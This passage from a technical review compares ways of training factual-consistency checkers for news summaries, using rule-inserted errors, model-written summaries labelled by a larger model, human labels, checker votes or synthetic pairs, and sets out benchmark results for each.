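With the intrinsic code, the model might write that the mayor would "repair five schools in June". With the extrinsic code, it might write that she would "sell the town hall in June". In a real example from the paper, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". The new sentence is grammatical and reuses parts of the article, but is wrong about who faces the charges.

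The labels are noisier than those from a simple swap. The researchers checked 200 of the supposedly false summaries and found that 86% of the intrinsic ones and 81% of the extrinsic ones were false. In the rest, the model had often guessed the original phrase or chosen one with a similar meaning. The extrinsic code produced the intended type of error only 65% of the time, perhaps because copying from the lists is easier than inventing something.

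### Results on annotated summaries

The FactCC paper compares its classifier with two BERT classifiers trained on human-written pairs, one on MultiNLI and one on FEVER. All three were tested on model-written summaries that humans had labeled. The first two columns of results give balanced accuracy, and the last gives the error rate on Falke and colleagues' sentence-pair test.

| Trained on | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | Misordered sentence pairs |
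|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 51.4% | 59.9% | 32.1% |
| FEVER | 52.1% | 55.2% | 34.3% |
| FactCC's rule-made errors | 72.7% | 54.1% | 30.0% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, FactCC, which was trained on text with artificial errors, scored more than 20 points higher than the model trained on MultiNLI. But FactCC's training data also used whole news articles as premises, and MultiNLI does not. In the sentence-pair test, where article length plays no part, FactCC led by only two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 373 pairs. Much of its advantage on CNN/Daily Mail may therefore come from training on long news articles rather than on the errors.

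The MultiNLI classifier did best on XSum, where summaries heavily rephrase their articles. The researchers had expected this because people wrote the MultiNLI hypotheses in their own words, while FactCC's consistent examples are article sentences or light rewordings of them.

Falsesum did better than FactCC on all four benchmarks in the Falsesum paper. Utama and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers on MultiNLI, either alone or with 100,000 manufactured examples added. Three columns give balanced accuracy. The reranking column gives the share of articles for which the classifier ranked a consistent summary first, using the 107 articles from Falke and colleagues that had both consistent and inconsistent summaries.

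| Training data | FactCC summaries | Reranking | QAGS | SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, whole article | 57.9% | 51.4% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| MultiNLI, article split into sentences | 72.1% | 68.0% | 71.1% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI and FactCC's errors | 73.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% | 60.0% |
| MultiNLI and Falsesum's errors | 83.5% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 65.2% |

Adding FactCC's errors worked about as well as splitting the article. It was slightly worse for reranking, two points better on the FactCC summaries and QAGS, and almost five points better on SummEval. This again suggests that the errors helped mainly by giving the classifier practice with long premises. Falsesum beat splitting by 4 to 11 points, so the classifier must have learned something more from Falsesum's data.

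Long premises alone were not enough, however. Training on 100,000 examples from DocNLI instead gave an average of only 55% over the four benchmarks. That may understate DocNLI's value, because the dataset is mixed and a random sample of it contains fewer news summaries than Falsesum does. When Lee and colleagues trained on all of DocNLI, it did about as well as FactCC's dataset.

Falsesum's lead over FactCC also has more than one possible cause. The datasets differ not only in their false examples but also in their consistent ones, which are reference summaries in Falsesum and article sentences in FactCC. A classifier that has learned to accept reference summaries should wrongly flag fewer paraphrases, whatever errors it has learned to catch.

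MFMA provides a cleaner test of whether more plausible errors help. Lee and colleagues trained the same classifier on errors filled in by a model given the masked article and on errors filled in by a model without it. Both datasets used reference summaries as their consistent examples. On four sets of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, balanced accuracy averaged 73.9% with the article and 62.8% without it. On three sets of XSum summaries, it averaged 60.9% and 54.5%. The model without the article was also not trained on the task, which probably made its errors even cruder.

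On XSum, MFMA had no advantage over a classifier trained on FEVER, whose false claims were written by people. Both averaged 60.9%. MFMA was trained only on CNN/Daily Mail, so the change of news source may have lowered its accuracy somewhat.

### Invented errors and real ones

To see whether invented errors resemble real ones, Goyal and Durrett sorted both by hand. Their taxonomy has four main categories, which they illustrate with an article about a dispute between Apple and an Australian regulator over the iPad:

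- Entity errors involve names, dates or quantities. A summary might merge the lawyer Paul Anastassiou and the phone company Telstra into "Paul Telstra".
- Event errors misreport what happened or who did it, for example by adding a press conference that the article never mentions.
- Noun-phrase errors attach a wrong or invented description to something.
- Other errors include repetition and ungrammatical text.

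They divided the first three categories into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. Applying the categories requires some judgement. Both researchers annotated 50 summaries and agreed on which words were wrong 74% of the time. When both had marked an error, they agreed on its category 84% of the time.

The errors differed between news sources. In 100 XSum summaries by BART, 60% of the errors were extrinsic, meaning that they introduced material not found in the article. Goyal and Durrett trace this partly to BART's training data, because most XSum reference summaries also contain such material. On CNN/Daily Mail, only 14% of the summaries contained an error, and in most of these errors BART garbled information from the article while shortening or merging sentences. In one case, two boys from Delaware were in hospital after a trip to the US Virgin Islands, and the summary put them "in critical condition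 at the U.S. Virgin Islands".

FactCC's rules rarely produce anything like this. They create some intrinsic event errors, but almost all are pronoun swaps. They also take replacement names and numbers from the article, so the training data contains little of the invented material that is common on XSum.

Goyal and Durrett then trained three types of classifier on each kind of artificial error. One judged the summary as a whole, and the other two judged each grammatical link in it. They tested the classifiers on new examples made in the same way and on real summaries with human labels. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three types.

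| Invented errors | Tested on | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, as in FactCC | New invented errors | 94.8% to 96.4% | 94.3% to 96.1% |
| Rules, as in FactCC | Real summaries | 72.3% to 76.7% | 50.9% to 53.6% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | New invented errors | 91.2% to 97.8% | 95.9% to 97.9% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | Real summaries | 64.4% to 72.1% | 51.6% to 54.2% |

All the classifiers scored above 90% on artificial errors, but none scored more than about four points above chance on real XSum summaries. Models wrote nearly all the summaries in both the XSum and CNN/Daily Mail tests, so machine authorship cannot explain why the classifiers did so much worse on XSum.

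The best of the three classifiers reached 78.7% on XSum after training on 2,000 human-labeled XSum summaries, most of them written by models, so the task was not too hard to learn. The same classifier scored only 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, which supports the view that the errors in the two sources have little in common.

The type of error probably explains only part of the failure on XSum. The invented data treated reference summaries as consistent, but about three quarters of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported material. Many examples therefore trained the classifier to accept the kind of addition it later had to reject, and this would have happened even if the invented errors had matched real ones perfectly.

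Cues in the wording may also have raised the scores on invented errors. Utama and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only test, in which a RoBERTa classifier had to recognise false summaries without seeing the article:

| Dataset | Accuracy without the article | Always guessing the more common label |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 82.2% | 50.8% |
| DocNLI | 78.5% | 53.6% |
| Falsesum | 69.4% | 50.0% |

A sentence like "Mayor Ana Ruiz said he would close two libraries" looks odd even to someone who has not read the article. A classifier trained on FactCC's data can therefore do well on new examples partly by looking for signs of editing, which real summaries do not have. The result for DocNLI is surprising because Yin and colleagues describe it as having few such cues. Falsesum has the weakest cues of the three, but they still raise accuracy 19 points above chance.

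Goyal and Durrett found that accuracy on invented errors rose steadily during training, while accuracy on real CNN/Daily Mail summaries went up and down. High accuracy on invented errors is therefore a poor guide to when training should stop. Developers use some real summaries to help choose the final version of the classifier. FactCC and MFMA both used the FactCC team's 931 labelled examples for this, so both methods still rely on some human labels.

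### Errors in how facts connect

Some real errors are especially hard to imitate by changing one phrase at a time. In *On the Intractability to Synthesize Factual Inconsistencies in Summarization*, Luo, Fan and colleagues examined which errors two leading checkers missed in FRANK, a set of summaries annotated with the type of each error. The checkers were MFMA and SummaC-Conv, which relies on an NLI classifier trained on human-written pairs.

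| Type of error | Missed by SummaC-Conv | Missed by MFMA |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference: a pronoun refers to the wrong person or thing | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Discourse link: statements joined in the wrong way | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| Grammar | 31.6% | 30.6% |
| Wrong person or thing | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Wrong verb or relation | 18.1% | 21.9% |
| Wrong circumstance, such as time or place | 15.5% | 20.0% |
| Information not in the article | 2.4% | 9.6% |

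One summary contains a coreference error. The source article reports that the president of Barcelona football club said the team had no plans to replace Luis Enrique and were very happy with him. The summary leaves out Enrique and has the president say that the team "are very happy with him", so "him" seems to mean the president. FactCC's pronoun swap would not create this error, because the pronoun is unchanged and only the name it refers to is missing.

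One summary contains a discourse-link error. The article describes goldfish "weighing up to 2kg and koi carp up to 8kg", and adds that the carp grow to a metre long. The summary describes the goldfish as "weighing up to 8kg and one metre in length". Both checkers passed it. As with the stitched sentence about the Frasers' home, every word comes from the source, in the original order.

Luo and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate all such errors. Developers could add a new rule whenever a checker misses an error, but they would have to keep doing so as summarisers change. Some errors, such as wrongly joined statements, are also hard to define precisely enough for a rule.

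The goldfish example supports this argument less than it seems to. Deleting "2kg and koi carp up to" from the article's sentence gives exactly the false summary, so a rule that removes words from the middle of a sentence could have produced it. But many such deletions would leave a true sentence, so a person or a program would have to check the labels.

Invented training data does not explain all the missed errors. SummaC-Conv learned mainly from human-written pairs, yet it missed the same share of coreference errors as MFMA. Even the classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on labelled model output missed about half of the coreference and discourse-link errors, so these errors are probably inherently hard to detect. The discourse-link figures may be imprecise. They are consistent with a sample of just 21 errors, in which case the two checkers differ by only two summaries.

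The low miss rates at the bottom of the table are weak evidence of accuracy because they don't count false alarms. Most of the information that FRANK's annotators could not find in the source articles is probably in FRANK's XSum summaries, only about 5% of which are consistent. A checker that rejected nearly all of these summaries would therefore miss almost none of that information. Lee and colleagues measured MFMA's balanced accuracy on them at only 59.6%, which suggests that it often failed to tell consistent summaries from inconsistent ones.

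### Whether better errors can close the gap

Supporters of the approach can argue that these failures come from particular error generators, not from invented errors in general. Luo and colleagues tested MFMA, which replaces names and noun phrases, but did not analyse which errors a Falsesum-trained classifier misses. Falsesum can insert an argument from one statement into another, so it could in principle attach the carp's weight to the goldfish.

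Falsesum's results give the reply some support. Utama and colleagues removed one type of error from the training data at a time, keeping the number of examples the same. Average performance on the four benchmarks fell by 5.0 points without intrinsic errors and by 2.2 points without extrinsic ones. Three of the benchmarks and most of the fourth consist of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, where intrinsic errors are more common, so this is the pattern one would expect if added errors help most when they match real ones.

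The researchers also divided the FactCC test summaries into five groups by how much they copied from the article. Training on Falsesum's data gave better results than training on FactCC's in every group. The difference was greatest in a group with very high overlap, where the classifier trained on FactCC's errors accepted nearly every summary as consistent with the article and scored close to 50%. Falsesum's false summaries often consist of phrases from the article, which may have taught the classifier not to treat copied wording as evidence of consistency.

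However, none of this shows that Falsesum works on heavily rephrased summaries. Its training data come from CNN/Daily Mail, and XSum makes up only a quarter of one benchmark, QAGS. The paper gives no separate result for XSum. Falsesum's smallest gain over FactCC, 1.6 points, was also on QAGS.

Balachandran and colleagues tested FactEdit on XSum, but the evaluators they used had also been trained on artificial errors. For XSum summaries by BART, the FactCC score rose from 21.9 to 23.9 after FactEdit's corrections and fell to 7.0 after corrections by a model trained on rule-based errors. They conclude that training on rule-based errors transfers poorly to real ones. However, FactCC was barely better than chance on XSum, so a higher score is weak evidence that a summary has become more accurate.

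Lin and colleagues tested their peer-review detectors on 20 real errors that nobody had inserted. After training on inserted errors, the Qwen3-32B detector found one more of the real errors and raised fewer false alarms. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B found 16 instead of 14, and its false-alarm rate fell from 34.0% to 23.1%. A change of threshold alone would not increase detections and reduce false alarms together. But the two models gained only three detections in total, and people had made all 20 errors, so the test does not show that training on inserted errors prepares a detector for a language model's mistakes.

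In a separate check, Lin and colleagues ran their detector on 13,803 human-written reviews and inspected 200 of the passages it flagged. Only 11 were real errors. In some of the false alarms, the reviewer had accurately quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review. The detector flagged these passages because it had learned to recognise exaggeration as a type of inserted error.

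## Training on text that models wrote

Inserted errors often differ from the ones that language models make. An alternative is to train the classifier on text that models wrote, mistakes included, but that text is harder to label. A sentence is known to be wrong if a program has swapped a name in it, whereas a model's summary may be right or wrong. Researchers have obtained labels from a much larger model, from human annotators and from votes among existing checkers.

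### Labels from a larger model

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five sizes of T5 on XSum's one-sentence BBC summaries and had each model summarise the same CNN and Daily Mail articles. A larger model, the 540-billion-parameter FLAN-PaLM, received each article as the premise and each summary as the hypothesis, and answered yes or no when asked whether the hypothesis followed. This produced about 1.4 million labelled summaries.

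| Summaries by | Labelled consistent | Labelled inconsistent | Share inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 88,129 | 190,012 | 68% |
| T5-base | 161,177 | 118,480 | 42% |
| T5-large | 195,681 | 81,986 | 30% |
| T5-3B | 229,097 | 45,662 | 17% |
| T5-11B | 233,815 | 39,423 | 14% |

The researchers used models of several sizes because small and large models make different mistakes. One article describes Los Angeles firefighters and city crews rescuing a fire engine from a sinkhole in a neighbourhood where flooding had been reported. In a model's summary, a single firefighter rescues the engine, and the sinking engine causes the flooding. None of FactCC's rules would produce that summary from a sentence in the article.

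The table also shows that T5-small wrote 40% of the inconsistent summaries but only about 10% of the consistent ones, so a classifier could gain some accuracy just by recognising T5-small's style.

Ten researchers in the field checked 100 of the labels, half of them "consistent" and half "inconsistent", and agreed with 89. Ten of the 11 mistakes were inconsistent summaries that FLAN-PaLM had labeled "consistent". Prompting FLAN-PaLM to confirm its labels, and dropping the summaries whose labels it did not confirm, raised label accuracy by about five points but did not improve the trained classifier.

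In the main experiment, Gekhman and colleagues trained T5-11B on ANLI plus the new data. Average ROC-AUC on the five sets of news summaries in *TRUE* rose from 82.7 to 87.8. FLAN-PaLM itself averaged 84.9, and the smaller model beat it on all five sets. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the smaller model did better because it had trained on one task and on the right kind of text. ROC-AUC rose by eight points on SummEval but only from 77.9 to 78.1 on MNBM, the BBC summaries of Maynez and colleagues.

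The method also works in other languages, because it needs no parser or hand-written rules. Adding 100,000 English examples to the training data of a multilingual classifier raised its ROC-AUC on summaries in 45 languages from 71.6 to 73.8. The same number of examples split across English, French, Spanish and German raised it to 75.3.

### An equal-size comparison with inserted errors

TrueTeacher's dataset is much larger than most rival datasets, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared the methods at equal size. They took 100,000 examples from each dataset, added each sample to ANLI and trained T5-11B on the result. The samples had balanced labels and used only CNN and Daily Mail articles as sources. The table gives the average ROC-AUC on CNN/Daily Mail summaries, on BBC summaries and on all five *TRUE* datasets.

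| Added to ANLI | CNN/Daily Mail | BBC | All five datasets | Change from ANLI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | – |
| FactEdit | 83.0 | 74.0 | 78.4 | −3.6 |
| DocNLI | 80.6 | 82.0 | 80.0 | −2.0 |
| FactCC | 84.2 | 81.3 | 82.4 | +0.4 |
| Falsesum | 87.8 | 75.4 | 80.8 | −1.2 |
| TrueTeacher | 87.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 | +4.4 |

The last column is the difference between the averages. The paper reports differences of +6.4 for TrueTeacher and −1.6 for FactEdit, but the paper's averages give different values for both.

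On CNN/Daily Mail summaries, training on Falsesum's inserted errors worked as well as training on TrueTeacher's real model errors. TrueTeacher's lead comes from the two datasets that contain only BBC summaries, QAGS-X (87.8 against 75.2) and MNBM (76.3 against 60.5). On the other three datasets, the differences between the two methods cancel out.

TrueTeacher's five summarisers were trained on BBC summaries, so its classifier trained on BBC-style summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The other four methods started with only CNN and Daily Mail text. Gekhman and colleagues treat the BBC summaries as an unfamiliar domain and credit TrueTeacher's robustness to the variety of model-written text, but familiarity with BBC style could explain its lead just as well as machine authorship can.

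### Changing the author while matching the labels

TrueTeacher's data differ from Falsesum's in the source of the summaries and the accuracy of the labels. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gekhman and colleagues built datasets with the other two combinations. For one, they used FLAN-PaLM to relabel Falsesum's perturbed human summaries. For the other, they kept TrueTeacher's model-written summaries but deliberately corrupted some of the labels.

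| Summaries | Labels | T5-11B | T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed human text | Falsesum's own | 80.8 | 73.5 |
| Perturbed human text | FLAN-PaLM's | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Model-written | FLAN-PaLM's, spoiled to match Falsesum's | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| Model-written | FLAN-PaLM's | 86.4 | 81.9 |

Replacing perturbed human summaries with model-written ones raised ROC-AUC by 4.7 points for T5-11B and by 5.6 for the much smaller T5-base. This is more direct evidence than a comparison of whole methods, because the training set-up and number of examples stayed the same and label accuracy was roughly equal.

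Better labels alone added almost as much, 4.5 and 5.4 points. The two gains overlap, because once FLAN-PaLM had supplied the labels, switching to model-written summaries added only 1.1 points for T5-11B and 3.0 for T5-base. A developer with a large classifier and a good source of labels may therefore gain little from collecting new model output.

To spoil the labels, the researchers first needed an estimate of Falsesum's accuracy. They averaged the two figures from Utama and colleagues' manual check to get 83.5%. TrueTeacher's labels were 89% accurate, so they flipped labels at random to add another 5.5 points of error. Flipping a wrong label makes it right, which means that if a share f of the labels is flipped,

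new error rate = 0.11 × (1 − f) + 0.89 × f

An error rate of 16.5% therefore requires flipping about 7% of the labels.

The match in label accuracy is only approximate, because Utama and colleagues checked only the supposedly false summaries. The other half of Falsesum's data consists of human-written reference summaries. If nearly all of those are consistent, about 92% of Falsesum's labels are correct. The labels spoiled to match them would then be less accurate than Falsesum's, and the experiment would understate the benefit of model-written text.

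The labelling errors also follow different patterns. Random flips are unrelated to a summary's wording, whereas Falsesum labels every edited summary false, even when the edit changed nothing important. A classifier trained on those labels can learn to treat signs of editing as evidence of an error. FLAN-PaLM's labels weaken that link, so the gain from relabelling may come partly from making this cue less reliable.

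The two sets of summaries also differ in other ways, including abstractiveness, the degree to which a summary uses its own words. Gekhman and colleagues multiplied the share of words copied from the article by the average length of the copied passages, and got 2.15 for TrueTeacher and 2.76 for Falsesum. This gap is small compared with the scores for FactCC (7.93) and DocNLI (15.20), so copying is unlikely to explain much of the result.

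Style and error type are more serious confounds. The model-written summaries imitate the BBC's style, and their errors arose as a model condensed an article, whereas Falsesum's came from refilling gaps in a finished summary. The ablation results are averages over all five datasets, so they do not show whether the gain was again concentrated on BBC text. To isolate the effect of authorship, the experiment would also need human-written summaries of the same articles, in the same style and with accidental errors.

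### A few thousand human labels

Luo and colleagues used human labels. They took the validation sets of the six datasets that Laban and colleagues had assembled and removed every summary whose article also appeared in a test set. That left 2,857 summaries, nearly all written by models.

So few examples can easily lead a large classifier to memorise them. The researchers therefore started from a DeBERTa model already trained on MultiNLI and adjusted it with LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a small correction:

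W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and B has 8 columns, as in this study, B and A together contain 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. Luo and colleagues applied this to only some of the model's matrices, and so trained 0.14% of its 0.9 billion parameters.

The table gives balanced accuracy for the resulting classifier, FactFT, and for two variants. One was trained without any data from the dataset it was tested on. The other used the same DeBERTa model but was trained on FactCC's rule-generated errors instead of real summaries.

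| Test set | SummaC-Conv | FactFT | Target dataset left out | FactCC's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 64.7% | 82.3% | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| FactCC | 89.5% | 91.0% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| FRANK | 81.6% | 87.1% | 86.8% | 78.2% |
| SummEval | 81.7% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| Polytope | 62.7% | 51.0% | 57.9% | 60.9% |
| XSumFaith | 66.4% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| Average | 74.4% | 75.8% | 76.7% | 74.4% |

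FactFT has a slightly higher average than SummaC-Conv. It does better on the first four datasets, by 18 points on CoGenSumm, but clearly worse on Polytope and XSumFaith.

Luo and colleagues blame the imbalance of those two datasets, in which only 6.5% and 10.4% of the test summaries are consistent. Imbalance in a test set does not by itself lower balanced accuracy, but imbalance in the training data can. Only about 12 of the 201 Polytope summaries available for training FactFT were consistent, as were about 8 of the 129 summaries of BBC articles. Training on such data could easily lead a classifier to label almost all text of this kind inconsistent, and FactFT did reject many consistent summaries in both test sets.

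The variant without the target dataset fits this explanation, since leaving out Polytope's and XSumFaith's own examples improved results on them by seven and five points. However, Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that, in this variant, they used the left-out dataset to choose which version of the classifier to keep.

Polytope also has different annotation rules. Omissions count as inconsistencies, although a summary can leave something out without containing any unsupported claim. More model-written training data would not remove this concept shift unless the labels followed Polytope's rules.

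Judging by ROC-AUC, the two failures seem to need different remedies. On Polytope, FactFT scores 66.8 and SummaC-Conv 62.4, so FactFT ranks the summaries better and a different threshold would probably help. On XSumFaith, FactFT scores 64.7 and SummaC-Conv 70.2, so FactFT ranks the summaries worse, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

The last column of the table shows that an average reveals little about real and inserted errors. Training on a few thousand real summaries scored about seven points higher than training on FactCC's much larger artificial dataset on the first four datasets, but eight to ten points lower on the other two. The two training sets differ in author, type of error and source of labels, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

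Repeating examples of the rarer label is a simple safeguard against skewed training data. Agarwal (2024) did this in each of the 11 training datasets used in *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains*. Most of the datasets contain NLI pairs or similar human-written material. About a tenth of the examples are human-rated news and how-to summaries, most of which were written by models.

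### Votes from existing checkers

A third way to label texts is to combine the outputs of existing checkers, which requires neither annotators nor a very large model. *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses three: SummaC, QAFactEval and a DeBERTa model trained on NLI data. The texts it labels are mainly BART summaries of CNN, Daily Mail and BBC articles and replies from two dialogue models.

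The checkers use their score ranges differently, so the researchers worked with ranks. A score in a checker's lowest quarter counts as a vote for "inconsistent" and a high score as a vote for "consistent", and the method allows a checker to abstain in between. A statistical model then estimates how often each checker is right from how often the checkers agree, without any human labels. If consistent and inconsistent texts are equally likely beforehand,

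P(consistent | votes) = C ÷ (C + I)

C is the probability of the observed votes if the text is consistent, and I is their probability if it is not. Suppose the first of three checkers is right 80% of the time and the other two 70%. If the first two vote "consistent" and the third votes "inconsistent", C is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.168, and I is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.042. The probability that the text is consistent is then 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.042), or 0.8. The new classifier learns from this probability instead of a yes-or-no label, and the researchers drop the texts with the least certain labels.

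Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the checkers make independent mistakes. SummaC and the DeBERTa model are both NLI classifiers, so they may well fail on the same sentences, such as those whose words all come from the source. The formula would count their shared mistake as confirmation.

The method still worked well on average, raising the DeBERTa model's ROC-AUC on nine *TRUE* datasets from 80.3 after training on NLI pairs to 84.8 after further training on the weak labels. Among the sets of summaries, the largest gain was on MNBM, from 73.5 to 83.0. That is higher than TrueTeacher's 78.1, although TrueTeacher's classifier is about 25 times as large. WeCheck's training data included summaries of BBC articles, while TrueTeacher's contained only summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which again suggests that matching the training data to the target matters.

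Two of Wu and colleagues' ablations show that training on model-written text does not always improve an evaluator. When they skipped the NLI training and used only the weak labels, ROC-AUC fell to 68.5, far below the score from training on human-written NLI pairs alone. When they trained on the dialogue replies without the summaries, the average fell from 80.3 to 77.8. They suspect that the two dialogue models, which had not been pretrained on large amounts of text, were too weak to provide useful examples.

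### Machine-written pairs made for training

The data in TrueTeacher, FactFT and WeCheck contain whatever errors the summarisers happened to make. Other developers have had language models write training pairs with particular properties, which makes rare cases easier to cover. *MiniCheck* (2024) uses this approach to train a classifier to combine facts from several sentences.

Its first procedure starts from a claim that a person wrote. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into simple facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only when read together. For the fact that a mayor will close two libraries, these might be "The mayor will close every library north of the river" and "There are two libraries north of the river". GPT-4 then writes a document containing all the sentences. To create an example where the claim is unsupported, it writes another document that leaves out one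 of the sentences.

The second procedure starts from news articles. GPT-4 summarises part of an article in one sentence, and the program then deletes source sentences one at a time and records which facts the remaining text still supports. Both procedures create errors by changing the source and leaving the claim unchanged. The same claim can therefore appear with both labels, so its wording gives the classifier few cues about which label is correct.

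The final training set has 14,000 of these pairs and 21,000 from ANLI. The table gives average balanced accuracy on the ten datasets in LLM-AggreFact at the time.

| Training data for Flan-T5 | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold tuned for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI examples only | 59.9% | 69.1% |
| With both kinds of synthetic pair | 74.7% | 75.1% |

The synthetic pairs added almost 15 points at a fixed threshold but only 6 with tuned thresholds. More than half of their benefit at the fixed threshold therefore came from shifting the scores to suit that threshold, which matters to users who have no labelled examples for tuning.

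Each procedure also worked without the other. Accuracy at the fixed threshold was 71.5% with the first alone and 72.7% with the second alone. In the first, GPT-4 wrote the documents, and the claims were originally human-written, although a model split and recombined many of them. In the second, people wrote the documents and GPT-4 wrote the claims. The benefit thus did not depend on claims that a model had written from scratch. The synthetic documents average more than 160 words, about three times the length of ANLI's premises, and training on longer documents may account for part of the gain.

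AlignScore instead relies on a large training set of 4.7 million text pairs, converted from the data of seven tasks, including question answering, paraphrase detection and summarisation. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), it scores a long text by splitting the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, finding the best-matching chunk for each sentence of the text and averaging those chunks' scores. AlignScore averaged 70.4% on the same ten datasets at a fixed threshold, and further training on MiniCheck's 14,000 pairs raised that to 72.7%.

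Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) focused on variety of genre in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*. One language model wrote premises in 38 domains, from recipes to legal documents, and another wrote a hypothesis and a label for each. The resulting 685,000 pairs contain no human-written text. The table shows ROC-AUC for T5-large on seven of the *TRUE* datasets.

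| Test set | Text being checked | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Human-written claims | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| VitaminC | Human-written claims | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| MNBM | BBC summaries | 79.3 | 79.5 |
| QAGS-X | BBC summaries | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| FRANK | Summaries from both news sources | 79.2 | 90.1 |
| SummEval | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 61.6 | 79.8 |
| QAGS-C | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 58.1 | 81.3 |

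Longer premises are more likely than exposure to machine-written text to be the main reason for the gains. Half of the synthetic premises are paragraphs, which MultiNLI lacks. The gains are 18 and 23 points on CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries usually have several sentences, and almost zero on MNBM, where most of the summaries are also machine-written but only one sentence long.

The advantage also shrank as the classifiers grew. With T5-11B, training on the synthetic pairs gave an average score of 85.75 across all 11 datasets, compared with 85.69 for a mixture of MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI (which GPT-3 drafted and people revised). TrueTeacher's data did better, at 88.06. Hosseini and colleagues had expected this because TrueTeacher was built for consistency checking. Their own generator was trained on MultiNLI and wrote and labelled a hypothesis for each premise, whereas TrueTeacher's errors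 arose in real summaries of full-length articles.

Later work still adds specially designed pairs. *FactCG* (2025) uses graphs to construct claims that can only be checked by linking several facts. Removing both kinds of graph-based data from the training set of its RoBERTa classifier lowered balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact by 1.9 points on average, and by 8.1 points on the CNN/Daily Mail part.

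### What the labels cost and how they age

A classifier that learns from another model's labels can also learn its mistakes. FLAN-PaLM erred mostly by accepting faulty summaries, so many unsupported claims are labeled acceptable in TrueTeacher's training data. Because these errors mostly run in one direction, they don't cancel out over a million examples as random errors tend to. Among the synthetic pairs that MiniCheck's developers checked by hand, about 80% had correct labels, while individual human annotators averaged 85% to 88% accuracy.

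The teacher also determines what counts as an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, 2026) compared automatic labels with human ones for 900 answers by three language models. The automatic labels came from word-overlap measures, an NLI classifier and seven prompted judges. Many of these methods made most of their mistakes in one direction. The human annotators had judged whether each answer was factually correct. For most combinations of judge and generator, agreement with the human labels improved when the judge was asked about correctness instead of support from the reference text. A teacher prompted to judge the wrong property would pass concept shift on to every classifier trained on its labels.

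Generators also change faster than training sets. The strongest summariser in TrueTeacher's data is T5-11B, yet *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) still tests TrueTeacher's classifier as a first filter, before a large model looks for individual errors. The large model never examines summaries that the filter classifies as consistent, so any new kind of error that TrueTeacher misses goes undetected.

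How quickly a classifier becomes outdated probably depends on how much the errors in generated text change. In Huang and Lane's benchmark, detectors trained on labelled model output lost much of their accuracy on other tasks and generators. But in Lin and colleagues' tests, scores changed little when a different model inserted the same types of error.

Collecting new errors becomes harder as models improve. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason for inserting errors into its benchmark. Natural errors are infrequent, differ between models and are expensive to annotate. TrueTeacher avoided the shortage by using weak summarisers, but training an evaluator on the mistakes of T5-small may prepare it poorly for those of a much stronger model.

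Human labels are still needed. Gekhman and colleagues used 1,431 human-labelled summaries to choose both FLAN-PaLM's prompt and the final version of their classifier. Testing only on synthetic examples can hide poor performance on real ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a classifier was trained on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. The classifier performed poorly on real images, but a test on synthetic images alone would not have revealed this.

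For a consistency checker, the equivalent of real images is a labelled sample of output from the model under evaluation, and the sample may have to be large. If a checker catches 70% of errors, measuring that rate to within about nine percentage points takes roughly 100 unsupported texts. *Hunt Instead of Wait* found error rates of 0.6% to 5.7% in data analysis. At those rates, annotators would have to read between about 1,750 and 16,700 randomly chosen outputs to find 100 unsupported texts. Reading only the outputs that the checker flags would be much less work, but that sample would contain none of the errors the checker misses.
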